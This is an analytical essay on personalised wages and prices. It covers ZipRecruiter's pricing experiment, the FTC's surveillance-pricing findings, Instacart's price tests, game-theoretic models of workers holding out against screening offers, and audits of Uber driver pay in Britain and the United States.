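Rhodes and Zhou mention that their model also fits employers that personalise wages based on workers' preferences between jobs. Suppose there is a warehouse at each end of the street, and each worker can do a task worth $30 to either one. Travelling the whole street still costs $8. If each warehouse sets a single wage, both pay $22. If both make personal offers, wages range from $22 for a worker who lives next door to a warehouse to $30 for one who lives halfway between them. The average wage is $26, and nobody earns less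 than they would under a single wage.

Employers get some power over workers from the fact that workers prefer different jobs. A rival can weaken that power with personal offers, because it can pay a particular worker just enough to make up for a longer commute or a less pleasant job. A single employer that makes personal offers uses the same information to hold pay down.

The warehouse result requires both employers to bid for the same worker at about the same time, with equally good information. It fails for a courier who has only one app, or a worker who has never heard of the other warehouse. It may also fail if one platform has years of records of which jobs a person accepted and a new rival has none. And if many people stay at home at the going wage, like buyers who go without when everyone is charged the same price, some workers will have only one employer worth working for. That employer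 can pay them the lowest wage they would accept, even if there are many others in town.

### Personal prices at ZipRecruiter

The theory leaves open whether buyers gain or lose in a given market. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) measured the effects at ZipRecruiter, an American website that matches job seekers with employers. Job seekers use the site free and employers pay a monthly fee, so the buyers were businesses. The study covered small businesses, typically with fewer than 50 employees and one to three jobs to fill.

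In September 2015, 7,867 prospective customers reached the company's payment page. Each was shown one of ten monthly prices at random, from $19 to $399. The usual price was $99. Demand was quite insensitive to price, since the share who signed up was only about a quarter lower at $199 than at $99. Before seeing a price, customers had answered questions about their business and the job they were advertising, such as its location and whether it came with medical benefits. Dubé and Misra turned the answers into 133 variables and estimated how each kind of customer responded to price. They then calculated the most profitable single price, $327, and the most profitable price for each customer.

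These are the predicted results per prospective customer. An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so its revenue is close to its profit.

| Prices | Revenue | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| $327 for everyone | $39.01 | $95 |
| Personal, with no upper limit | $46.57 | $71 |
| Personal, up to $499 | $42.21 | $93 |

Without a limit, personal prices raise profit by 19 per cent compared with the best single price, $327, and reduce buyers' total surplus by 25 per cent. Although 63 per cent of customers would pay less, their reductions are mostly modest, and a minority face increases large enough to outweigh them. Those who pay more tend to be larger businesses that offer good benefits to full-time staff. Dubé and Misra also tried two welfare measures that give more weight to customers who gain little, and personal prices scored higher than the single price on both.

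Buyers lose about $24 each on average, while the company gains less than $8. Total surplus falls, rather than rising as it would under perfect price discrimination, presumably because the estimates are imperfect and some customers who value the service highly refuse the high prices they are offered.

The loss depends a good deal on prices that nobody tested. About a quarter of the personal prices were above $399, the highest in the experiment, and one was $6,292. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499. With prices capped at $499, profit still rises by 8 per cent and buyers lose only 2 per cent of their surplus. The cap protected buyers well in this case, but removed more than half of the extra profit.

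The 63 per cent figure also needs care because it relies on a comparison with $327, a price ZipRecruiter had never charged. Every predicted personal price was higher than the $99 customers were paying at the time. Dubé and Misra defend the comparison by arguing that the company would have learned what demand it faced and raised its price anyway. It did raise its price soon afterwards, but to $249. Compared with that price, the capped personal prices reduce buyers' surplus by about 11 per cent.

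A second experiment that autumn tested the predictions on new customers. ZipRecruiter charged some of them $99, some $249, and some a personal price of up to $499. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices, close to what the model had predicted. The company clearly gained by abandoning its $99 price. The further gain from personalising, about 10 per cent, is less certain, since a difference that large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

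Dubé and Misra then asked what would happen if the company could use only some of its information. They sorted the customers' answers into six types, such as location and job benefits, and tried 62 combinations. All 62 left buyers worse off in total than the $327 price, and the best preserved 87 per cent of their surplus. Bergemann and colleagues had proved that a grouping that helps buyers exists, but this company's data didn't provide one. However, buyers did slightly better when the company used all six types than when it used only a certain three, so a law that removes some kinds of data and leaves others could make buyers worse off.

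Even with everything customers had told it, the company would have earned only 30 per cent of what perfect price discrimination would bring. Firms may learn more from other kinds of data than from a form. Rhodes and Zhou cite an estimate that Netflix could have raised its profit by about 13 per cent by basing prices on people's web browsing, but hardly at all by using demographic information alone.

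### What sellers are known to do

ZipRecruiter let researchers publish its prices, which companies rarely do. To find out what other companies were doing, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight firms in July 2024 to hand over information about "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set prices. These firms, which included consultancies and software companies, help others set prices. The FTC published its staff's first findings in January 2025, based on documents from six of the firms, including Mastercard and McKinsey.

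The six intermediaries had at least 250 clients between them, from grocery chains to online casinos. Some of their tools set prices for whole stores. Others could use a person's location, purchases, abandoned shopping carts or mouse movements to decide which products, discounts or prices to show. Some tools for business-to-business sellers could produce a targeted price in milliseconds during negotiations over a quote. Several intermediaries told clients to expect revenue to grow by 2 to 5 per cent.

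The staff found that tools for personalising prices were on sale, but they did not measure the prices that individuals paid, so the findings don't show how often sellers used the tools to personalise prices. The report's most striking cases are hypothetical, such as a shop that shows new parents more expensive baby thermometers, or a pharmacy that withholds a discount from regular customers because they would probably buy anyway. Some of the firms denied that their products set individual prices. The commissioners also disagreed about publishing so early, and Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accused the outgoing majority of rushing the summaries out after only a couple of months of documents.

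Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports tests of real prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. The advocacy group ran the tests in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. Volunteers met by video call or in person, added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their Instacart carts at the same time, and took screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in usable records.

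About three quarters of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where an item's price varied, the highest was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and for whole baskets the gap was about 7 per cent. Groundwork Collaborative calculates that this could amount to $1,200 a year for a family of four. That figure compares a family that always gets the highest basket price with one that always gets the lowest, so the real difference would be smaller if families' prices varied between orders.

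The researchers also checked whether the price differences followed age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart. They found only small differences between groups, none statistically significant. This is evidence against personalised prices, and it is what one would expect if the company was assigning prices at random to see how shoppers reacted. It doesn't rule out personalised prices, because 193 people across five tests are too few to reveal a weak pattern, and the researchers did not have the detailed purchase records that a company might use.

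Instacart's reply supports the same reading. In a statement that CBS reported on 11 December 2025, the company said "These tests are not dynamic pricing" and that prices never changed in real time. It said ten of its retail partners were testing prices in the app, much as retailers had long done in their shops. Instacart stopped the tests less than two weeks later, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* reports that the company promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would now see the same prices.

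Random tests can still be a step towards personal prices. Dubé and Misra derived ZipRecruiter's personal prices by combining the results of a random test with what customers had said about themselves. Instacart's chief executive had described a more modest aim, to learn "which categories of products" customers were most price-sensitive about. But the company also knew what its customers had bought before, and Groundwork Collaborative reports that Instacart's software could use age, household income and purchase history in experiments.

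## How can an agent learn the least a person will accept, and can the person resist?

ZipRecruiter worked out its personal prices by testing random prices on thousands of strangers. A firm that deals with the same person every week can also learn from that person's answers to its offers. People may notice this, and once they expect it, they have a reason to answer differently.

### Where an estimate comes from

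A firm may know a lot about a person before they make contact. Kala lists what Uber probably knows about a driver, including age, sex, home location, cancellations and past offers. Home location is useful because a driver who is about to go home may take a trip in that direction for less. Firms can also buy personal data. *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information* (Taylor, 2004) reports that targeted mailing lists sold for about $150 per 1,000 names in 2001.

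An agent can learn more about an individual from the offers that person has accepted and refused. If a courier refused $12 last week and accepted $14 this week, the least the courier will accept is probably between the two. A second job or an unpaid bill can change that minimum by next week.

An agent can also learn a person's limit from what they say while bargaining. Someone who asks for $16 would presumably accept $16, and someone who mentions that the rent is due on Friday has revealed how long they can wait. In the headphone experiment, a model estimated shoppers' limits from conversations in which nobody had stated a budget. But a worker can falsely claim to have another offer at $20, so an agent should give that claim less weight than a refusal of $18, which means giving up a job.

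These sources also differ in how easily a person can change them. Acquisti and Varian (2005), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, studied sellers that base prices on past purchases, and buyers who can protect themselves. They point out that few people would move to another postcode to get a cheaper book, but many might delete a cookie (the small file that lets a website recognise them) or put off buying. Most of the theory of resistance is therefore about what people accept and refuse.

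### What one refusal reveals

Suppose a job is worth $30 to a firm. Half the available workers would do it for $10, and the other half want at least $22. The firm can't tell them apart, so it offers one of them $16.

If people refused only because of the pay, one answer would settle the matter. But people also refuse because they are busy or didn't see the message. Say that one in five of the $10 workers refuses for reasons like these. Out of 100 workers, 10 of the $10 workers and all 50 of the $22 workers then refuse. Among these 60 people, only 10 would work for $10, so a refusal lowers the chance that the firm is dealing with a $10 worker from 50 per cent to 17 per cent. In general, if that chance is *p* beforehand and a $10 worker refuses with probability *r*, Bayes' rule gives the chance after a refusal as

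*pr*/(*pr* + 1 − *p*)

If the firm has one more offer to make, offering $10 earns it $20 with probability *p*, and offering $22 earns it $8 for certain. The low offer is better when *p* is above 40 per cent. One refusal is enough to push *p* below that level and raise this worker's next offer from $10 to $22. An acceptance would have shown that this was a $10 worker, and the next offer would have stayed at $10.

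The starting estimate matters too. If 80 per cent of workers would do the job for $10, one refusal lowers the estimated chance that a worker would accept $10 to 44 per cent, and the firm still offers $10. The firm offers $22 only after a second refusal, which lowers the chance to 14 per cent.

### The screening game

A worker who would accept $10 and understood all this might refuse $16 on purpose, giving up $6 today to gain $12 tomorrow, and the firm should expect that. Hart and Tirole's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988) analyses the problem for a seller who deals repeatedly with the same buyer and cannot promise to ignore what it learns. Kala adapts their game to Uber and its drivers.

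In the simplest version, the firm makes the same worker one take-it-or-leave-it offer today and another tomorrow. The job is worth $30 each time, and the worker's reservation wage is again either $10 or $22. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today. This time, the worker never refuses by accident.

If a far-sighted $10 worker accepts today's offer, the firm learns that the worker would do the job for $10, so it offers $10 tomorrow and the worker gains nothing that day. If the worker refuses, the firm takes them for a $22 worker and pays $22 tomorrow, a gain of $12 that is worth $10.80 today. The firm must therefore offer at least $20.80 today to make accepting as good as refusing. Real $22 workers refuse $20.80, so the firm learns from the answer which kind of worker it has.

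A short-sighted $10 worker looks only at the offer on the table. This worker accepts $10 today and gets $10 again tomorrow.

Screening costs the firm something, because it loses a day's work from every $22 worker. The alternative is to pay everyone $22 both times, which earns $8 today and $8 tomorrow, or $15.20 in today's money. If the firm opens at $20.80, it earns $9.20 today and $20 tomorrow from each $10 worker, worth $27.20 in all. From each $22 worker it earns only tomorrow's $8, worth $7.20. If *p* is the share of $10 workers, the average is

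27.2*p* + 7.2(1 − *p*) = 7.2 + 20*p*

This is more than $15.20 when *p* is above 40 per cent. (The firm could also pay $22 today and $10 tomorrow, but above 40 per cent this earns less than screening.)

If workers are short-sighted, the firm first offers $10 and earns $20 twice from each worker who accepts, which is worth $38 after discounting. Its average profit per worker is then 7.2 + 30.8*p* dollars, where *p* is the share of workers who accept $10, and screening pays once *p* is above 26 per cent. Kala's formula gives 25 per cent because it leaves out discounting.

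Far-sighted workers benefit in two ways. When *p* is between 26 and 40 per cent, the firm doesn't try to screen them and pays everyone $22. When *p* is a little above 40 per cent, the firm has to pay far-sighted workers $20.80 to reveal themselves. Whether or not Uber sets pay like this, Kala's practical lesson for drivers is that they can raise their earnings by turning down some good offers early on.

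### The cost of holding out

That advice is harder to follow for someone who needs the money today. If a worker values tomorrow's dollar at *v* dollars today, the opening wage that makes them reveal themselves is 10 + 12*v* dollars. When *v* is 0.90, that wage is $20.80. A worker with an overdue bill might value tomorrow's dollar at only 30 cents, and would accept $13.60. So would a patient worker who thinks there is only a one in three chance of getting another offer.

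The firm therefore has a reason to find out who can't afford to wait. An agent that learns from a conversation that someone is short of cash can make that person a lower first offer, even if their reservation wage is the same as everyone else's.

Platforms can make it even harder to refuse an offer. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2023) cites press reports that couriers for DoorDash, an American delivery app, may stop receiving requests after they decline a long trip. At the Asian ride-hailing company the paper studies, drivers earned points for time worked and orders completed, and those with more points over the past thirty days got priority for new orders. A driver who refused a trip to hold out for better pay could therefore end up with lower priority for later orders.

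### When a refusal stops working

Refusing can also fail because the firm doesn't believe the worker needs more. Suppose 80 of every 100 workers would do the job for $10, the other 20 would do it only for $22, and the firm opens at $10. If all 80 accept, the firm knows that anyone who refuses needs $22, and will offer them that tomorrow. A $10 worker would then do better to refuse. But if all 80 refuse, the firm learns nothing from a refusal and offers $10 again.

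The outcome lies between the two. About 13 of the 80 $10 workers refuse, along with the 20 real $22 workers. The $10 workers then make up about 40 per cent of the 33 who refuse, which is just enough for the firm to be willing to repeat its $10 offer. The firm earns $27.73 per worker on average, compared with $23.20 if it had opened at $20.80. The $10 workers gain nothing whether they accept or refuse, and the firm never hires the $22 workers.

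*Screening by mode of trade* (Beccuti and Möller, 2021) solves the two-period game in full. With these numbers, its formula implies that the firm opens at $10 instead of $20.80 once the share of $10 workers passes about 65.5 per cent. Kala's version has no such switch because it assumes that an indifferent driver always accepts.

Kala's advice to drivers therefore needs a qualification, because in a two-offer game, refusing the first offer raises pay only if enough people really would turn the job down at the lower wage. If most people have few alternatives, the firm has good reason to repeat a low offer after a refusal.

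### Why a firm might promise to forget

Economists call the underlying problem the ratchet effect. Someone who shows that they would accept worse terms gets worse terms from then on, so people try to hide it. The term is associated with planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) describes a worker who hides how productive they are because the firm would demand more if it knew.

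The ratchet hurts the firm as well, since it has to pay people to reveal themselves or do without some of their work. Suppose the firm could make a binding promise not to use today's answer in tomorrow's offer. Workers would have nothing to lose by accepting any wage above their minimum, and the firm would make its best single offer twice. That offer is $22 if the share of $10 workers is below 40 per cent, and $10 if it is above. These are the firm's profits per worker:

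| Share of $10 workers | No promise, short-sighted workers | No promise, far-sighted workers | Binding promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $16.44 | $15.20 | $15.20 |
| 50% | $22.60 | $17.20 | $19.00 |
| 80% | $31.84 | $27.73 | $30.40 |

A firm with far-sighted workers never loses by making the promise, and usually gains. Acquisti and Varian prove a version of this for sellers. In the wage example, the firm earns $15.20 by paying $22 twice, 38*p* by paying $10 twice, and 7.2 + 20*p* by opening at $20.80. The last amount always lies between the other two, so one of the flat wages is always at least as profitable as screening. If its workers are short-sighted, the firm would rather not make the promise.

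Workers may not want the promise. If half of them are far-sighted $10 workers, each gains $10.80 if the firm screens but nothing if it makes the promise, because it then pays $10 both times. In this example, the promise helps $10 workers only if they are short-sighted and make up between 26 and 40 per cent of the workforce, in which case they get $22 each time instead of $10.

Taylor finds a similar reversal in a model with two sellers, where the first can sell its customer list to the second. If buyers don't anticipate the sale, the first seller may set a high experimental price to find out who will pay it, and both sellers want the trade in lists to be legal. When buyers do anticipate it, some of those who would pay a high price deliberately refuse. The list becomes worthless, the first seller often has to cut its price, and both sellers would be better off if customer information stayed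 confidential.

It is hard for a firm to make such a promise believable. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' information. When it went bankrupt in 2000, its creditors regarded the customer list as one of its most valuable assets, and Taylor reports that only a legal challenge by the Federal Trade Commission stopped the list from being sold. A promise not to use information within the same company is even harder to check, and Taylor thinks it may be practically impossible to make a binding one.

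### Longer relationships

Few couriers receive exactly two offers. With three, a $10 worker who reveals themselves today gives up $12 on each of the next two offers, a loss worth $10.80 plus $9.72 today. To make up for that loss, the firm would have to open at $30.52, which is more than the job is worth. The $22 workers would accept that offer too, then leave when the next offer was $10, which Gerardi and Maestri call the "take the money and run" strategy. So the firm can no longer separate the two kinds of worker with a single offer.

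According to Taylor's summary, the seller in Hart and Tirole's longer game generally has to charge a low price and learns nothing until near the end. The equivalent for wages is a firm that pays $22 most of the time, even to people who would work for $10. A long relationship should give an agent more chances to learn the least a worker will accept, but it also gives the worker more to lose if the agent finds out.

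I would be a strange labour market in which everyone reasoned like this for years.

Holding out works only if workers are patient, their reservation wages are steady and the firm cannot commit to its future offers. The third condition may be the first to fail. A firm that can commit does best by repeating its best one-period offer, a standard result that Gerardi and Maestri use as their benchmark. An AI agent programmed never to raise its offer comes close to such a commitment. If more than 40 per cent of workers would take $10, the agent offers $10 every time, and workers gain nothing by holding out.

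Without that kind of commitment, a worker can sometimes hold out even when the firm knows their reservation wage exactly. Suppose the relationship has no fixed end and the firm knows the worker would accept $10. Both sides expect the worker to refuse anything below $20, and expect the firm to pay $10 from then on if the worker ever gives in. Accepting $19 would gain the worker $9 over their reservation wage today and nothing later. Refusing gains nothing today but $10 every time afterwards, which is worth $90 at a discount factor of 0.9. The worker would therefore refuse $19, and the firm, expecting this, offers $20.

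Gerardi and Maestri prove a general result of this kind for workers whom the firm can hire again after a refusal. It also allows many other outcomes, including some in which the worker gets nothing. The theory shows that an accurate estimate does not by itself give the firm the whole surplus, but it doesn't predict which expectations people will settle on.

### Hiding

Workers can also escape the ratchet by returning under a new account. Suppose half of the workers are far-sighted $10 workers, and the firm offers newcomers $20.80. Someone who could open a new account for free would take $20.80 today and again tomorrow. The firm would never make its $10 offer, so it would stop paying extra to learn about people. It would treat everybody as a newcomer and pay its best flat wage, $10.

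Hiding makes sense for each worker but hurts workers as a group. *Hide and Seek*, a model of repeat purchases from a single seller, reaches the same conclusion about buyers. When anonymity is free, all buyers choose it, and the seller makes its highest profit. Making anonymity more expensive can help buyers, but only up to a point. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Liang's one-page lecture summary of Hart and Tirole, shows why the seller gains from anonymity. A seller that rents to anonymous buyers earns as much as one that can commit to its future prices, because it has no record of each buyer's past choices that would tempt it to change its prices later.

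Like the promise, this depends on people being far-sighted. A short-sighted worker who is anonymous may be much better off if $10 workers are scarce enough that the best flat wage is $22.

Firms can also give people a reason to be recognised. Acquisti and Varian cite one-click checkout and personal recommendations, which a shop can offer only to customers it knows. They find that basing prices on past purchases can then be profitable even if buyers are far-sighted, as long as the buyers who would pay most also value the extra service most. Similarly, a ride-hailing driver with thirty days of points would lose by opening a new account, which would start at the back of the queue. Many workers can't start again under a new identity anyway, because a platform that checks driving licences will recognise them.

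### Refusing together

One person's refusal can protect others. Suppose 30 of every 100 workers would do the job for $10, and most of those 30 are short-sighted. If the firm opens at $10, the short-sighted ones accept, and anyone who holds out gets $22 the next day. Opening at $10 is worthwhile only if more than 87 per cent of the $10 workers are short-sighted. If one in seven of them would hold out, the firm does better to pay everyone $22 from the start, including the six in seven who would have accepted $10. Acquisti and Varian analyse the same kind of mixture among buyers. The protection disappears if the agent can tell beforehand who will hold out, because it can then make its low offers only to the others.

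An agreement among workers can achieve more. In the earlier case, half of the workers would accept $10. If all of these workers can bind themselves to refuse anything below $22, the firm learns nothing from a refusal and pays $22 both times. Its profit falls from $17.20 to $15.20 per worker, and each $10 worker's gain rises from $10.80 to $22.80. The total gain also rises, from $22.60 to $26.60 per worker, because the firm no longer turns away the $22 workers on the first day.

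The agreement is weakest at the last offer, because if the firm ignores the agreement and offers $11, each $10 worker is better off accepting than going home with nothing. Members would need some way to punish those who give in, or at least to find out who they are, which is difficult when offers are private. New arrivals who never joined the agreement are also a problem. Gerardi and Maestri cite work by Carmichael and MacLeod showing that a long-lived firm and a succession of short-lived workers can sustain cooperation if entry to the market is difficult. That condition doesn't hold on a platform that almost anyone with a car can join.

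Buyers have sometimes resisted without an agreement, by comparing prices and complaining. In September 2000 Amazon sold DVDs to different customers at prices that differed by up to 40 per cent, based on what they had bought before. Taylor reports that after privacy groups criticised the experiment, the company apologised and refunded 6,896 people.

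## What does the evidence from platform pay show?

Customers discovered Amazon's DVD pricing experiment by comparing prices. Ride-hailing drivers have compared their pay for years, and some are convinced that the apps pay each of them as little as they will accept. Researchers have since collected millions of trip records to find out what happened when algorithms replaced fixed rates. Drivers' pay mostly fell, but it is much harder to tell whether this was because the algorithms estimate what each driver would accept.

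### What drivers report

Dubal developed the idea of "algorithmic wage discrimination" during more than eight years of fieldwork among Uber and Lyft drivers, mainly around San Francisco. The fieldwork began in 2014, after the first protest outside Uber's headquarters, and included thousands of hours of drivers' meetings, protests, hearings and group chats.

The drivers described a base fare plus surges, which pay more in busy areas, and "quests", which pay a bonus for completing a set number of trips. Any of these could differ from driver to driver. A driver called Ben said that if the typical surge was 10, somebody else might have 8, and nobody knew why. The bonus for a hundred rides in a week might be anything from $50 to $200, and some drivers got no quest at all. Many also believed that Uber sent them fewer trips as they got close to the target. That complaint came up 28 times in Dubal's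 interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022. It would need checking against trip records, because drivers notice quiet periods more when they are close to a bonus.

Drivers who depended most on the apps often compared the work to gambling. "You've got it figured out, and then it all changes," said Dietrich, who drove part-time in Los Angeles. TUC (2026), a report by Britain's trade union federation, describes the stress that dynamic pay causes British platform workers and its effects on their families.

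Drivers are not always good judges of their own pay, though. Rideshare Drivers United, a Californian drivers' group, calculated that its members earned an average of $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits. When its organisers presented the figure to 65 drivers, none believed they earned so little until they had worked through their own numbers. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) found in *FairFare* that drivers in Colorado made the opposite mistake, guessing that Uber kept 55 per cent of their fares when it kept 33 per cent. Fieldwork is better evidence of what it is like to work for an algorithm than of how the algorithm sets pay.

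Uber denies that it profiles people. In a December 2021 letter that Dubal quotes, the company called suggestions that it varied prices in this way "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". Dubal points out that outsiders cannot check this. The letter also came before Uber replaced its fixed rates for drivers, in 2022 in much of the United States and in 2023 in Britain. In early 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that it was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", guided by drivers' preferences and behaviour. That is strong evidence that Uber tailors something to individual drivers, but it could be the pay for the same trip or the choice of trips they are sent.

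### Before and after dynamic pay in Britain

Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance, and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20 per cent and later 25. In 2023 it switched to dynamic pay, starting in London in February. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently. Uber also removed fares from drivers' weekly reports and forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid.

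Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got round this by using data protection law, which lets people in Britain demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made these requests for 258 drivers. The Oxford researchers pieced together the records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

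Hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time a driver spends going to collect passengers and carrying them. A British employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends waiting for a trip with the app on. These are the averages for the years before and after the switch, adjusted for inflation but with no deduction for fuel, insurance or repairs:

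| Working time | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Roughly four fifths of the fall in pay including waiting came from longer waits. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers were busy for about 60 per cent of their working time before the switch and 53 per cent after it. If that share had stayed at 60 per cent, pay including waiting would have fallen only to about £21.50. Uber doesn't need to know anybody's reservation wage to lengthen waits. Drivers who discussed the data with the researchers blamed a wave of new recruits, and one pointed out that it costs Uber nothing to have every driver on the road at once.

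The audit also measured Uber's take rate, the share of the passenger's payment that the company keeps. The mean stayed at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29 per cent. This can happen when Uber takes more than before on most trips but takes very little, or loses money, on some others. For example, five trips with take rates of 5, 20, 29, 33 and 38 per cent have a mean of 25 and a median of 29.

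Uber can also keep a larger share of the money passengers pay while its average take rate stays the same. Binns and colleagues found that Uber now takes a larger percentage of more expensive fares. If it keeps 15 per cent of a £10 fare and 35 per cent of a £30 fare, its average take rate is still 25 per cent, but it keeps £12 of the £40, or 30 per cent.

This helps to explain the audit's finding that the amount left for Uber after paying the driver rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour of a driver's time on trips. Binns and colleagues call this Uber's surplus, but it differs from the surplus from a deal in the sense used so far, because it is calculated without considering the least the driver would have accepted and before deducting Uber's other costs. The comparison is also rough. The earlier period, from January 2020 to February 2022, includes the pandemic, the following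 year is missing because Uber's records stopped showing what passengers paid, and the amounts do not appear to be adjusted for inflation, which was high between the two periods.

The averages include drivers who joined or left during the two years. For the 114 drivers with records throughout, average hourly pay including waiting fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this as a larger fall than for the whole sample, but its figures show a smaller one, perhaps because only the whole-sample figures are adjusted for inflation. Of the 114 drivers, 93 were worse off and 21 were better off. The two groups had earned similar amounts and worked similar hours before the switch. The 21 who were better off tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

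Drivers also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained models on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance, duration and time of day, and tried to predict pay in other years. Models trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay very poorly, but models trained on 2017 trips explained 79 per cent of the variation in pay in 2023 and 83 per cent in 2024. If the new way of setting pay had made it unpredictable, the 2017 models would probably have failed too. The 2022 models' failure may have more to do with the change in Uber's records that year.

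Binns and colleagues are cautious about what caused the changes they found, because they had no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system, and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may all have changed at the same time. They studied 258 volunteers out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain. The volunteers had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices, so they may have had more trouble with the company than most drivers. The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that this organisation commissioned the study.

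Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures in this report". It said that its average share of fares over a week had been stable for several years, although it varied between weeks and between drivers, and that drivers see what a trip could earn them before they accept it. The audit's unchanged mean supports Uber's claim of a stable average. But Uber's share of the money can grow even when the average percentage is stable, as the £10 and £30 fares show.

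### How much does Uber keep in the United States?

American estimates of Uber's take rate range from about a quarter to more than half, partly because people define it differently. Suppose a passenger pays $20, the driver gets $11, taxes and insurance cost $4, and $5 is left for Uber. The take rate is 45 per cent if it includes everything the driver doesn't get, and 25 per cent if it includes only Uber's $5. *Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Predatory Take Rates* (2025), by the American workers' rights group NELP, argues for the wider definition. The group objects that Uber leaves its own taxes and operating expenses out of its take rate but doesn't deduct drivers' petrol, repairs and insurance when it calculates their share.

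Calacci and colleagues calculated Uber's take rate by counting only the fees that Uber charged, as a percentage of the price without tips. They worked with a union in Colorado to build FairFare, a website where drivers can share their trip records. An earlier plan to have passengers scan a code in the car and enter their fare failed because drivers feared losing their accounts over complaints. The 45 Colorado drivers contributed 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. The average passenger paid $24.71, and the average take rate was 30 per cent. Another 440 drivers elsewhere averaged 28 per cent. The researchers left out rides on which Uber lost money, which raises these averages.

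In Colorado, the take rate peaked at about 44 per cent around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24 per cent in 2024. If algorithmic pay, which reached many American cities in 2022, had simply let Uber keep a larger share of each fare, the take rate should have risen. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* reports an estimate by the analyst Len Sherman, based on figures from several data companies, that the take rate had risen to 40 per cent by the third quarter of 2023. Sherman blamed algorithmic pricing for the rise. Sherman's take rate is the whole gap between the fare and the driver's pay, which explains some of the difference in level but not why Sherman's estimate rose while Colorado's fell. The Colorado sample had only 45 drivers, so changes in who was driving, and where, could have moved the average a good deal.

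*Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a drivers' union's analysis of tax data covering 1.4 million trips, reports a steep rise in the amount Uber took from the average fare, starting from $4.69 in 2019. This amount is in dollars, so higher fares could account for part of the rise even if Uber's percentage had stayed the same. Uber stopped publishing a worldwide take rate with its quarterly results in 2025, according to NELP's factsheet *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025).

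Even a perfect measure of the take rate would be little help in detecting personalised offers. A platform that keeps 40 per cent of every fare, whoever the driver is, could start paying easy-going drivers less and choosy ones more and still keep 40 per cent on average. Similarly, the firm in the earlier example paid five workers five different wages without changing the average.

### Cities that switched and cities that did not

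In 2022 Uber stopped paying drivers by time and distance alone in several large American cities and introduced "Upfront Fares", which an algorithm calculates from "several factors". The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported that it was unclear what all of those factors were. Because the change reached different places at different times, Kala had a comparison group, which the Oxford researchers lacked.

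The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that switched with the change over the same period in places that did not. Suppose average fares rise from $20 to $24 in cities that switch, and from $20 to $26 in cities that keep the old system. Fares rise by $2 less in the cities that switch, so the switch seems to have made fares there $2 lower than they would otherwise have been. This works only if fares in both groups of cities would have changed by the same amount without the switch.

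Kala finds that algorithmic pay lowered drivers' average earnings per trip and made earnings differ more between drivers. It also shortened drivers' waits between trips and reduced passengers' fares. Earnings fell most for drivers who rarely refused a trip. Kala takes this as a sign that Uber learns from drivers' answers and tailors its offers accordingly. The results are preliminary, so it is safest to rely only on their direction.

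Here are the British and American results side by side:

| | Binns and colleagues, Britain | Kala, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Before and after the switch | Places that switched and places that had not |
| Drivers' pay | Lower per hour | Lower per trip |
| Waiting | Longer | Shorter |
| Fares | Higher | Lower |
| Which drivers did worse | Those who accepted fewer trips, by a little | Those who refused fewer trips |

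Both studies find that drivers lost, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Some of the disagreement may come from their methods. In the example, fares rise by $4 or fall by $2 depending on the comparison, and waiting times can produce the same kind of contradiction if a wave of new drivers lengthens waits everywhere. The American design is better here because it can separate the effect of the switch from changes that affected all cities. The two countries may also really differ, since Uber chose its British algorithm a year later, for a different market, and under different employment law.

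The findings on which drivers did worse may not conflict, because Kala measures pay per trip and Binns and colleagues measure pay per hour. Suppose two drivers each complete two trips an hour at $10 a trip, making $20 an hour. After the switch, one accepts nearly everything, earns $9 a trip and completes 2.4 trips an hour. The other is choosier, earns $9.80 a trip and still completes two trips an hour. The first driver has lost more per trip but now makes $21.60 an hour, while the choosier one makes $19.60. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need both measures for the same drivers.

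If it did happen, advising drivers to refuse more trips could backfire. In the screening game, a refusal can raise the next offer, but the worker always gets a next offer and loses none of the shift waiting for it.

### Different offers or different choices?

Kala's results match the predictions of monopsony theory quite well, but drivers choosing between trips can produce much the same pattern without any personalised offers.

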